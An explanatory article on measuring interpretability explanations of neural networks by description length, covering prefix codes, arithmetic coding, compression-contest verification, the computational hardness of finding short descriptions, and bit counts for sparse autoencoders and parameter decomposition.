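# Checking compression claims about neural networks, and how the choice of code affects them

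## What does it mean to describe a neural network in a given number of bits?

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. The weights are set by an automatic training process, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards how the trained network does what it does. It is hard to tell when they have succeeded. One proposal is to grade an explanation by length, because someone who has found real structure in a network should be able to use it to reproduce the network, or part of its workings, from fewer bits than they would otherwise need. This idea comes from statistics, where Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the observation that any regularity in data can be used to compress it, and so treats the amount of compression as a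 measure of how much someone has learned.

Measuring a description in bits requires two parties, an explainer and a checker. The explainer, a person or an AI system, writes a message. The checker has a decoder, a program that turns messages back into the things they describe. The checker runs the decoder on the message, compares the output with the target, and counts the bits in the message to get the description length.

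In Grünwald's version, Mr. A and Mr. B meet in person to agree on what A might need to send and how to write it in binary. After they go home, they can exchange only binary strings. The description length counts the bits A sends after the meeting, but not what they agreed on there. They must choose the code before A sees the data, because otherwise he could let the single digit 1 stand for the whole dataset and report a description length of one bit. So a claim that a network takes a million bits is incomplete unless it specifies the decoder.

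### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each thing the explainer might send its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. A message usually contains many codewords in a row, and the decoder has to find where each one ends without commas, since a comma would be a third symbol. The usual solution is a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. In Grünwald's example, a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11, and any sequence of these codewords can be split in only one way. If c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either ab or ca.

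Prefix codes have a budget. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over everything that has a codeword. This is the Kraft inequality. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) treats each codeword as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The fractions that open with 0 fill the stretch from 0 to 1/2, the ones that open with 10 fill the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4, and in general a codeword of length L takes up an interval of width 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, the intervals never overlap, and together they cannot be wider than the whole line. The argument also runs backwards. Given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, cut intervals of the matching widths off the left end of the line, widest first, and read a codeword off each.

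A short codeword therefore leaves much less room for other codewords. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a description language solely by the inequality, and point out that in any such language at most 2^k objects can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A short description is evidence of anything only because so few objects can have one. Grünwald calculates that if someone fixes a code and then tosses a fair coin any number of times, the chance that the code saves more than 20 bits on the result is less than one in a million.

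Every prefix code with codeword lengths L(x) corresponds to a probability distribution, because the quantities 2^(−L(x)) are positive and add up to at most 1. If they add up to less than 1, the remainder can be assigned to outcomes that never happen. Conversely, for any distribution P, the lengths −log2 P(x), rounded up, satisfy the Kraft inequality, so a prefix code with those lengths exists. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability one in a million takes 20. P describes the code and need not be the distribution that generated the data.

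### From predictions to bits

Take 1,000 coin flips, of which 100 came up heads. At one bit per flip they cost 1,000 bits. Now suppose the explainer and the checker had agreed on the code for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Each head costs −log2 0.1, about 3.32 bits, and each tail costs −log2 0.9, about 0.152 bits. The total is 100 × 3.32 + 900 × 0.152, or about 469 bits. A code for the wrong coin saves less, and a sufficiently wrong one is worse than no code at all:

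| Code agreed in advance | Bits for 100 heads and 900 tails |
| --- | --- |
| Fair coin (raw) | 1,000 |
| 10% heads | 469 |
| 20% heads | 522 |
| 90% heads | 3,005 |

A tail can take 0.152 bits only if the explainer encodes flips together, because no codeword is shorter than one bit. Huffman coding, a classic method that gives each symbol a codeword with a whole number of bits, would use at least one bit per flip if applied to each flip separately, so it would save nothing here.

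Arithmetic coding avoids the problem by turning the whole sequence into one number. The explainer starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each flip, the explainer splits the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities (10% for heads, 90% for tails) and keeps the piece that matches the outcome. A tail followed by a head leaves the interval from 0.1 to 0.19. After 1,000 flips, the interval's width equals the probability of the whole sequence, about 2^(−469), and the explainer sends a short binary fraction that identifies the interval. The decoder makes the same predictions, repeats the same splits and recovers each flip by checking which piece contains the number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) puts the overhead above −log2 P at a bit or two for the whole message, plus a negligible amount for rounding on a real computer.

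The predictions can change at each step. A language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the tokens so far, so the same procedure works on text. The number of bits needed to encode a document is the sum, over its tokens, of −log2 of the probability the model gave to each one. That sum is the model's log loss in base 2, and training minimises log loss. Researchers therefore read a loss as a bit count, usually without producing an encoded message. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) states that the loss alone gives an estimate of the compression, without building the encoder.

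*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) scores 80 language models this way on newly published text. Google's Gemma-4-31B, for instance, compresses the text to 6.00% of its original size on average across 14 kinds of text, or 0.48 bits per byte. These figures leave out the bits needed to store the model. Delétang and colleagues report results with and without those bits for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on one gigabyte of Wikipedia. The model compresses the text to 8.9% of its size. Adding the weights, at two bytes each, brings the total to 1,408.9% of the size of the text. The smaller figure is correct for a checker who already has Llama 2, and the larger for one who needs the explainer to send it.

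### Paying for the model

The 469-bit figure has the same gap, because the checker knew in advance to expect a 10% coin. Suppose instead that the two parties had agreed only on a menu of nine coins, with heads at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% (the menu is Grünwald's). The explainer now has to name a coin, which takes log2 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the total rises to 472. This is a two-part code. The message states a model H and then states the data D with the help of that model, for a total length of

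L(H) + L(D | H).

Under the minimum description length principle, the explainer picks the H that makes this sum smallest. Counting both terms keeps a model from appearing to compress the data by memorizing it. A model that lists all 1,000 flips in order predicts them perfectly, so L(D | H) falls to zero. But stating the list takes 1,000 bits, which makes the total no shorter than the data. Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial with enough terms passes through every point exactly, but its coefficients take many bits to state. A fairly simple curve that misses most points by a little usually gives the shortest total. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a close relative, the minimum message length principle, in 1968.

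So far the menu of models has been small. The most generous menu is everything a computer can do. Fix a universal computer U, the reference machine, and let programs serve as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

Andrey Kolmogorov proposed this measure, K, in 1965. Grünwald's example is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a 10,000-bit string that a one-line loop can print. Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant. No program can compute K for every x, so practical work uses narrower languages, in which somebody can find the shortest description, or at least a decent one. The length of any message that decodes correctly to x, plus the length of its decoder, is still an upper bound on K.

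### What there is to describe in a network

The obvious way to describe a network is to store its weights. At 16 bits each, the 7 billion weights of Llama 2 take 112 billion bits, and general-purpose compressors shrink weights only slightly. Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of a smaller network, with 38 million parameters, to 92.2% of their original size with gzip and 89.1% with LZMA2. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that storing weights directly can greatly overstate their information content, especially when a large model has trained on little data. They prefer to encode the training process, which the decoder can repeat to get the same weights.

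A checker may care only about what the network computes, not about its weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the same function f as the network. K(f) can be far smaller than the length of any description of the weights, because many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, shuffling the 1,000 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes no outputs, but a message that records the exact order of the units uses about 8,500 bits to do so.

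Describing behaviour also requires a choice of inputs. Yang and colleagues count two predictors as equivalent when they agree on the observed inputs, and they show that the shortest rule that fits those inputs may be a shortcut that fails on others. In one of their examples, a model learns to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in training. A description of a network's behaviour on a million sentences covers only those sentences, and a shorter description may well leave out what the network does on other inputs.

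Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Much interpretability work studies them, and the most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second, smaller trained model. Its encoder turns the activations at one point in the network into a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each place in the list corresponds to a fixed direction, called a dictionary entry. The SAE's decoder takes the few active entries, those with nonzero numbers, multiplies each by its number, and adds the results to approximate the original activations. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 768 activations per token at each layer, one public SAE has a dictionary of 25,000 entries and uses about 65 of them at a time. Researchers hope that single entries will correspond to concepts a person can recognise, and often they seem to.

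*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the SAE as a message. An explainer sends the active entries for every token and the dictionary that turns them back into activations, and the description length is the total number of bits in both. This has the form of a two-part code. The dictionary's length stays fixed while the length of the active entries grows with the amount of text, so on a large dataset the active entries make up nearly all of the description length.

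### Exact and approximate descriptions

The decoder for the coin flips returned every flip exactly, so that description is lossless. The GPT-2 dictionary gives a lossy description, because it accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations and loses the rest. An explainer can make a lossy description lossless by also sending the residual, which is the difference between the target and the reconstruction, but the residual takes bits too, possibly many.

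Some targets cannot be described exactly. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) note that a continuous quantity has a finite code length only once someone sets a precision. The simplest scheme they describe is to fill the space with small balls of radius ε and send the number of the nearest ball. Weights and activations inside a computer already have finitely many digits, so they can be described losslessly, though we may not need every digit.

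A message can also describe a network's weights lossily while describing the training data losslessly. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) studies networks that begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, and finds that a network's estimated complexity falls as the allowed distortion grows. A coarsened network may still losslessly compress the training data into fewer total bits than the original network, because the bits saved on weights can outnumber the extra bits needed for its worse predictions.

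The explainer and the checker must therefore choose three things before they can agree on a number: a language, a numerical precision and an error model. The language matters because, as Grünwald concedes, the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. Precision also changes the count. Llama 2 takes 224 billion bits to write down at 32 bits per weight, twice as many as at 16. The error model specifies which errors the checker will tolerate without adding to the total, and how the explainer must encode the others, whose bits do count. It also depends on how error is measured. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to apply either to the reconstructed activations or to the change in the network's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

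## Why is a short description easy to check and hard to find?

Once the explainer and the checker have agreed on a code, the checker can test a claimed length without knowing how the explainer came up with the description. For a lossless description, the checker does this:

1. Run the decoder on the message, with limits on running time, memory and output size, and without access to the target.
2. Compare the output with the target.
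3. Count every byte of the message, and of anything else the decoder needed that was not part of the agreed code.

The claim fails if the decoder crashes, exceeds a limit or gets a single byte wrong. For a lossy description, the checker measures the error and compares it with the tolerance instead of requiring every byte to match. If the description passes, the count is valid no matter how long the explainer spent finding it.

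The comparison often uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The SHA-256 hash gives every file a 256-bit fingerprint. Some different files must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but nobody knows how to find two that do. So the checker can treat matching fingerprints as proof that the files are identical.

The count has to include the decoder if the explainer supplies it. The *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* of the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, which pays people to compress a 1 GB extract of Wikipedia, gives an extreme example. Someone could submit a 1 GB "decompressor" that prints the extract when given an empty archive. If only the archive counted, that entry would score zero bytes.

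Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, report running this kind of check on 117 valid compressors. Each entry had a compressor to write the messages and a decompressor to serve as the decoder. The decompressor could be at most 1 MB, and peak memory use at most 8 GB. The sixteen files totalled about 38 MB and included protein sequences, source code, Wikipedia text, particle physics measurements, astronomical images and pseudo-random numbers. Contestants could tune their programs on eight of the files, and the organisers kept the other eight hidden until the final evaluation.

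A script compressed each file, decompressed it, compared the SHA-256 fingerprints and recorded the compressed size. Any wrong file invalidated the entry's total. The organisers ran the script on an ordinary Dell laptop.

The challenge capped the decompressor at 1 MB but did not add its size to the score. A contestant could have used that space to store pieces of the public files, though not pieces of files that only the organising team had seen. The best entry, xEnc3, compressed the sixteen files to 21,200,660 bytes, 158,931 fewer than the established compressor paq8px, and 1 MB is more than six times that margin.

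### A valid description is only an upper bound

One of the public files, File D, looks like random noise, and general-purpose compressors stored it essentially unchanged. The team behind an entry called G7-V10 guessed that it came from rand(), a pseudo-random number generator in a standard Linux library. Such a generator starts from a number called a seed and computes a long sequence by a fixed rule, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a file looks random, G7-V10 tries every seed from 0 to 65,535 and compares each resulting sequence with the file. It found a match for File D and stored the whole file in 14 bytes, which specify the generator, the seed and the length.

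The 14 bytes don't include the generator's code, which is in the decompressor. But rand() takes perhaps a dozen lines to write, so the description would still be tiny if it included them, even though the file appears to have no structure.

The organisers had made a hidden counterpart, File L, with a different seed. File L therefore has a description about as short as File D's, and the organisers know that description. G7-V10's trick failed on File L. Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain why, but a search over 65,536 seeds can only succeed if the right seed is among them, so presumably File L's was not. A checker with only G7-V10's output for File L would correctly certify a length close to the raw file's, which is far above the shortest length.

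A successful check proves that N bits are enough to describe the target, but it doesn't show whether fewer would do. A valid description can even be longer than the thing it describes. In a follow-up test on 250 million bytes of JPEG images, an entry called G1-V22 decoded correctly but used 9.626 bits for each 8-bit byte.

Running the decoder is enough to check an explainer's claim to reproduce a network's behaviour from a million bits. This gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, which is all the checker needs for many purposes. It doesn't show that a shorter description is impossible or that the network has no further structure to find.

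### No program can always find the shortest description

A checker might try to compute the shortest length independently and compare it with the claimed one. When the reference code is a programming language, the shortest length is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), which can be approached from above by a procedure that lists all programs from shortest to longest. In round n, the procedure runs each of the first n programs for n steps. Whenever a program prints x and halts, the procedure keeps it if it is shorter than the best one so far.

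The length of the shortest program found so far can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), since the shortest program for x halts after finitely many steps. But nobody can tell when it has reached K(x), because shorter programs will usually still be running, and one of them might yet print x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide which programs will eventually halt.

No other procedure would work either, because no program computes K(x) for every x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program did. Then we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K exceeds 1,000,000. Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. The second program contains the first program, a short loop, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write, so its total length is, say,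 11,000 bits. But it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the program for K is longer, because we can raise the threshold to match, and writing down a threshold n takes only about log2 n bits.

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin applied the same trick to proofs. Take any system of axioms and rules in which a program can check proofs, and assume that the system proves no false statements about K. Now write a program that generates every possible proof, one after another, until it meets a proof of a statement of the form "K(x) > n", for whatever x. It then prints that x. The length of this program is about

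c + log2 n,

where c covers the axioms, the proof checker and the loop. If n is a good deal larger than c, the program is shorter than n bits and prints x, so the statement it found was false. Since the system proves no false statements of this kind, the proof cannot exist. For each system of axioms, then, there is a constant beyond which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string.

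For an ordinary programming language and the usual axioms of mathematics, c might be a few kilobytes. So nobody can use those axioms to prove that a network's weights need a description much longer than that, however large or messy the network is. Nearly all long strings do need a longer description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. A checker who draws a long file at random can therefore be confident that it has no short description, but can't be as confident about a trained network, because its weights aren't drawn at random.

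The Human Knowledge Compression Contest page gives an example of a short description that nobody can rule out. If the laws of physics are computable and the universe began in a simple state, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate the universe, find the Wikipedia extract inside the simulation and print it. Nobody could ever run this program, but it would still count as a short description because K doesn't depend on running time.

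### Searching under a time limit

A checker takes running time into account, and limiting that time makes the length of the shortest program computable. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define K^t(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. We can compute it by trying programs from shortest to longest, running each for at most t steps, until one prints x.

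The remaining difficulty is the number of programs to try. A 14-byte message has 112 bits, so there are 2^112 possible messages of that length, or about 5 × 10^33. The G7-V10 group had already done most of the work of finding the description by guessing everything in the message except the seed, so they needed at most 65,536 attempts.

Whether a general method could do much better than trying everything is a question about P and NP. A problem is in NP if a checker can verify a proposed solution in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and in P if an algorithm can solve it that fast. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that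 is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. This problem is also NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP.

Some restricted versions of the explainer's task are NP-hard too. The oldest example here uses grammars, which are lists of replacement rules that expand into exactly one string. The rules S → BB, B → AA and A → abc expand into abcabcabcabc, and their right-hand sides contain 7 symbols, compared with 12 in the string. To check a grammar, you expand it and compare the result with the string. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2005 that finding the smallest grammar for a string is NP-hard, and so is finding one within a factor of 8569/8568 of the smallest. That margin is about 0.01%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within 1%. But the best guarantee they could give for a fast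 algorithm was a factor that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

Circuits are closer to neural networks. In the minimum circuit size problem, the input is a table of a function's outputs on all 2^n inputs of n bits, and the question is whether a circuit of at most s logic gates computes the function. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) describes checking a proposed circuit by counting its gates, running it on every input and comparing each output with the table. Finding such a circuit seems harder, though the theory here is less complete. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) lists the problem as in NP but not known to be NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP).

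Researchers have proved that close variants of the problem are NP-hard. Rahul Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira showed this in 2020 for functions with several output bits. Shuichi Hirahara showed it in 2022 for tables with gaps, where the circuit only has to match the entries that are filled in. Both proofs use reductions that make random choices. Hirahara's version is the most relevant to interpretability, because an explainer who describes a network's behaviour on a million sentences is also trying to match a table with gaps.

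These results all concern the worst case, so they don't rule out an algorithm that finds the shortest description of nearly everything people care about and fails only on contrived inputs. The argument from cryptography has a stronger conclusion.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, even on typical inputs. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions existing, and cryptographers can use any one of them to build a secure pseudo-random generator, whose output no fast test can tell from true noise. Suppose such a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the generator's code together describe that output in perhaps a few thousand bits. A million truly random bits almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. So anyone who could quickly compute K^t, with t large enough for the generator to run, could tell the two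 apart, and the generator would not be secure.

So if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm computes K^t. File D's short description could be found because rand() is not secure and the seed was small. If the organisers had used a secure generator with a random 256-bit seed, nobody would have found the seed, even if they had published the generator's code.

In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions, which most cryptography depends on, exist exactly when K^t is hard to compute on average. K^t is the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit t, and "hard on average" here means that every fast algorithm for K^t gets the value wrong on a noticeable share of random strings.

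The cryptographic argument has limited bearing on trained networks, because nobody tried to hide a network's structure the way a cipher designer tries to hide the structure of the output. There may well be fast methods that find good descriptions of networks in practice. But if one-way functions exist, no fast method works on everything, so a checker can't take an explainer's failure to find a short description as evidence that there isn't one.

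### What was still open in late 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, or that P and NP differ, and the hardness of the search depends on this. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether any program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. An explainer could then find the shortest program one bit at a time, by asking whether some suitable program starts with 0, then, if so, whether one starts with 00, and so on. Goldberg and colleagues point out that proving this decision problem has no fast algorithm would prove P ≠ NP. They also reported in October 2026 that the problem was not known to be NP-complete.

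AI systems have recently settled many old questions in this area. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled, and still described it as open on December 3.

One result from that month weakened the evidence that short descriptions are hard to find. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. The exponential-time hypothesis was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

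Several hardness results relied on the hypothesis. Ilango used it in 2021 to show that finding the smallest logical formula for a function is hard. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which uses it to prove hardness for circuits without NOT gates, came out three months before the refutation. Their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow notes about such results in general, but they now need another argument. The theorems of Charikar and Hirahara don't use the hypothesis. The new algorithm is still far from polynomial time, so it doesn't resolve P versus NP.

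Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, did lower his confidence in P ≠ NP after the refutation, from 97% to 95% (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). He raised it to 96% after Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, in November. He and Fortnow disagree more about when a proof will come. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see one, by human or machine, while Aaronson thinks one could come within a year, or tomorrow.

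The check works the same way whether or not P = NP. A practical algorithm that proved P = NP would mostly be good news, because explainers could use it to find the shortest descriptions that decode within the time limit, which would make the bounds exact.

### When checking is expensive

All of this assumes that the decoder runs quickly, and some don't. These are the times Ribeiro and colleagues measured for the whole set of sixteen files:

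| Compressor | Bits per byte | Compression (seconds) | Decompression (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 5.326 | 1.66 | 0.19 |
| zstd-10 | 5.180 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| G5-V26 | 4.774 | 293.12 | 29.03 |
| G7-V10 | 4.557 | 12.37 | 2.51 |
| paq8px-1 | 4.463 | 7,636.61 | 7,643.13 |
| xEnc3 | 4.430 | 452.76 | 457.27 |

The gzip and zstd compressors search for repeated passages and replace each repeat with an instruction to copy the earlier occurrence. Their decompressors only have to copy, so they finish much sooner. paq8px predicts every bit and uses arithmetic coding, so its decompressor has to repeat every prediction and takes as long as the compressor, a little over two hours for 38 MB.

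Compression and decompression with paq8px took 15,280 seconds in total. The organisers also ran the selected entries and the other reference compressors three times on each of four larger files, of 250 million bytes each, but left out paq8px because it was too slow. At the speed in the table, its runs would have taken about two weeks on the laptop.

Decoders that predict are also fragile. If the checker's machine rounds one probability differently from the explainer's, the arithmetic decoder can pick the wrong piece of an interval and decode everything after that point incorrectly. G9-V1, an entry with a small neural predictor, avoids this by using only fixed-point arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine.

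Decoding is slowest when the decoder has to train a network. The weights of a large language model would take up more space than they saved on a 1 GB text, so a contestant can send an untrained network and have the decompressor train it on the text decoded so far. According to the Human Knowledge Compression Contest page, large transformers have compressed the Wikipedia extract to record lengths this way, but they ran too slowly for the contest, which allows about 100 hours on a single processor core. Checking is also slow under Finzi and colleagues' proposal to encode a network's training process, because the checker has to repeat the training, which hardly anyone could afford to do for a frontier model.

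A short message can also be designed to keep a decoder running for a very long time. A grammar of 40 rules, each of which doubles the one before, expands into more than a trillion symbols. The checker can handle this by stopping as soon as the output is longer than the target. A program that runs forever without printing anything is harder to catch, because Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. The checker therefore needs a time limit, and may reject a correct description that would have finished decoding a minute later.

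An alternative to a fixed cutoff is to charge for time. Leonid Levin proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity, written Kt, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log2 t : p prints x within t steps }.

Under this rule, doubling a decoder's running time adds one bit. The penalty is elegant but far too small to protect a checker from slow decoders. By the contest page's calculation, a program that runs for 30 days gets only 21 bits more than one that finishes in a second.

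## How have researchers counted the bits in explanations of neural networks?

Researchers have proposed several ways to count the bits in an explanation of a neural network. Some count the bits in activations, some count those in the weights the network uses on a given input, and some count those needed to support a claim about the network's behaviour. These totals measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another. Each proposal also leaves something uncounted, and a total may be short only because the explainer has moved bits into the uncounted part.

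### Sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde and colleagues, who treat an SAE as a message, charge for two things in each active entry: its place in the dictionary and its value. If the dictionary has D entries, the place takes log2 D bits. If a value takes B bits and L0 entries are active, the token takes at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D)

bits. For the public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 entries, a place takes 14.6 bits. They allow 7 bits for a value, which is an 8-bit number without its sign. With 65 active entries, that makes 1,405 bits per token.

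They compare this with two extremes. An explainer could skip the SAE and send all 768 activations at 7 bits each. Or the dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so one active entry would always be enough.

| Description | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary entries | Reported bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
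| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible sequence | 1 | 50,257^128 | 13,993 |

The last figure looks like a mistake. The formula gives 7 + 128 × log2 50,257, or about 2,006 bits, whereas multiplying the two terms instead of adding them gives 13,993. The SAE description is still shorter, but by much less. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also favours the SAE, because it loses 7% of the variance while they count the other two descriptions as lossless.

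These figures leave out the dictionary. For GPT-2, it holds 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 307 million bits at 16 bits each. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token over the raw activations, so the total savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 77,000 tokens. But the dictionary with one entry per sequence would need more than 10^600 entries, and a per-token count includes none of them.

Researchers usually train SAEs to use as few active entries as possible, because sparse explanations seem easier to read. A bigger dictionary nearly always allows fewer active entries, and in the limit it becomes a list of every input the network has received. Counting bits discourages bigger dictionaries, because they increase the number of bits needed to state the position of each active entry.

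Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same mean squared reconstruction error, 0.0150, and rounded the active entries to about 5 bits each, which barely changed the error. They then computed each SAE's description length from how often each entry took each value, and picked the SAE with the shortest one.

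SAEs with small dictionaries and many active entries learned small fragments of digits, while those with large dictionaries and few active entries learned nearly whole digits, much like the training images. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. A person would probably have chosen strokes too, which is encouraging, but this is one simple dataset, and the evidence that strokes are more interpretable comes from looking at a sample of the entries.

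### When should one feature become two?

Large SAEs often split a general feature into many narrow ones, such as dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to ask when this is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one entry for each, and use both when both features occur. Or it can have three entries, for A alone, B alone and the two together, so that it never needs more than one at a time. Their formulas give these lengths:

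| Tokens with both A and B | Dictionary | Average active entries | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% | A alone, B alone, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The three-entry dictionary is always sparser, but it gives a shorter description only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate entry for the pair.

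Both dictionaries carry the same information about A and B, though, so a code that encoded all the entries jointly would give them equal lengths. One has a shorter description here only because the explainer encodes each entry separately.

Encoding them separately fits a requirement that Ayonrinde and colleagues place on explanations. A short description can be useless to a human reader. A good enough compressor might shrink the activations further than any SAE, and nobody would learn anything from the archive. So they also require independent additivity: the explanation of several active entries together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one,

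e(z1 + z2 + …) ≈ e(z1) + e(z2) + …

Someone who understands "blue" and "ball" separately also understands "blue ball". If entries didn't combine this way, a reader might have to learn how they interact, and 25,000 entries form more than 312 million pairs.

An ordinary SAE decoder qualifies because it just adds up one vector per active entry. A decoder that combines entries nonlinearly generally doesn't, even if its messages are shorter. Tree-shaped dictionaries also qualify. If half of all tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per token. Sending first whether the token concerns an animal, and then, only if it does, whether it concerns a bird, takes 1.5 bits. But the average number of active entries rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so someone selecting for sparsity would reject the shorter description.

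Independent additivity partly answers the objection about unreadable codes. A checker can enforce it by restricting the form of the decoder, but a reader who can study an entry on its own may still not understand it. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the entries themselves as the explanation and don't include putting them into words. The labels that people attach to entries therefore add no bits to the count, whether they are right or wrong.

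### Describing the weights a network uses

An SAE describes the activations at some point in a network but not how the weights produced them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, try to describe the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the network's weights into C components. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should matter for any one input. For each input, the explainer lists the components the network used.

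They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and the rank of any other matrix is how many of these you have to add up to build it. Using a rank-one component costs log2 C bits to name it and α bits to say how much it contributed, which is the SAE formula with different letters. Two rank-one components that the network always uses together would cost 2α + 2 log2 C bits. Merging them into a single component of rank two saves a name, so the cost falls to 2α + log2 C. In general, the description length for an input x is

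L(x) = Σ (α × rank + log2 C),

where the sum runs over the components used on x.

In the derivation, α is a number of bits of precision. In practice, the explainer chooses it freely, and the choice can determine how many parts the network appears to have. If α is very large, every component ends up with rank one. If α is 0, rank adds no bits, so all the components merge and the method returns the whole network as its own explanation.

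Rank and the number of components in use change in jumps, so they are hard to optimise with the usual training methods. Braun and colleagues trained with smooth substitutes and gave each its own adjustable coefficient, so the bit count motivated their training objective but didn't appear in it. They recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors. On a fourth network, which they built by hand to compute four functions, small changes in the settings gave very different results. Even in the run they chose to show, some weights ended up in the wrong component.

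Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 main weight matrices into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 stayed in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. Naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits, at log2 9,972 bits each. With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

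The bit count here also leaves out the dictionary of subcomponents. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so all 9,972 contain between 15 and 38 million. The matrices they replace contain about 28 million, so the method may not shorten the description of the weights. It saves bits only in describing which weights the model used on a particular token.

### A decomposition that explains nothing

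Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to cheat. For every input in the dataset, someone could make up a component that produces the right output on that input. They could then add one last component that makes the total equal the network's real weights, and declare that no input uses it. Each input would need exactly one component, and the outputs would match perfectly. But the made-up components form a lookup table, which someone could build without looking inside the network.

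Counting the bits in the dictionary would expose this trick, since the dictionary would grow with the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use a stricter test, which requires that the output stay the same when the components an input supposedly doesn't need are switched off, in any combination and to any degree. The lookup table fails because switching on the components made up for other inputs would change the output.

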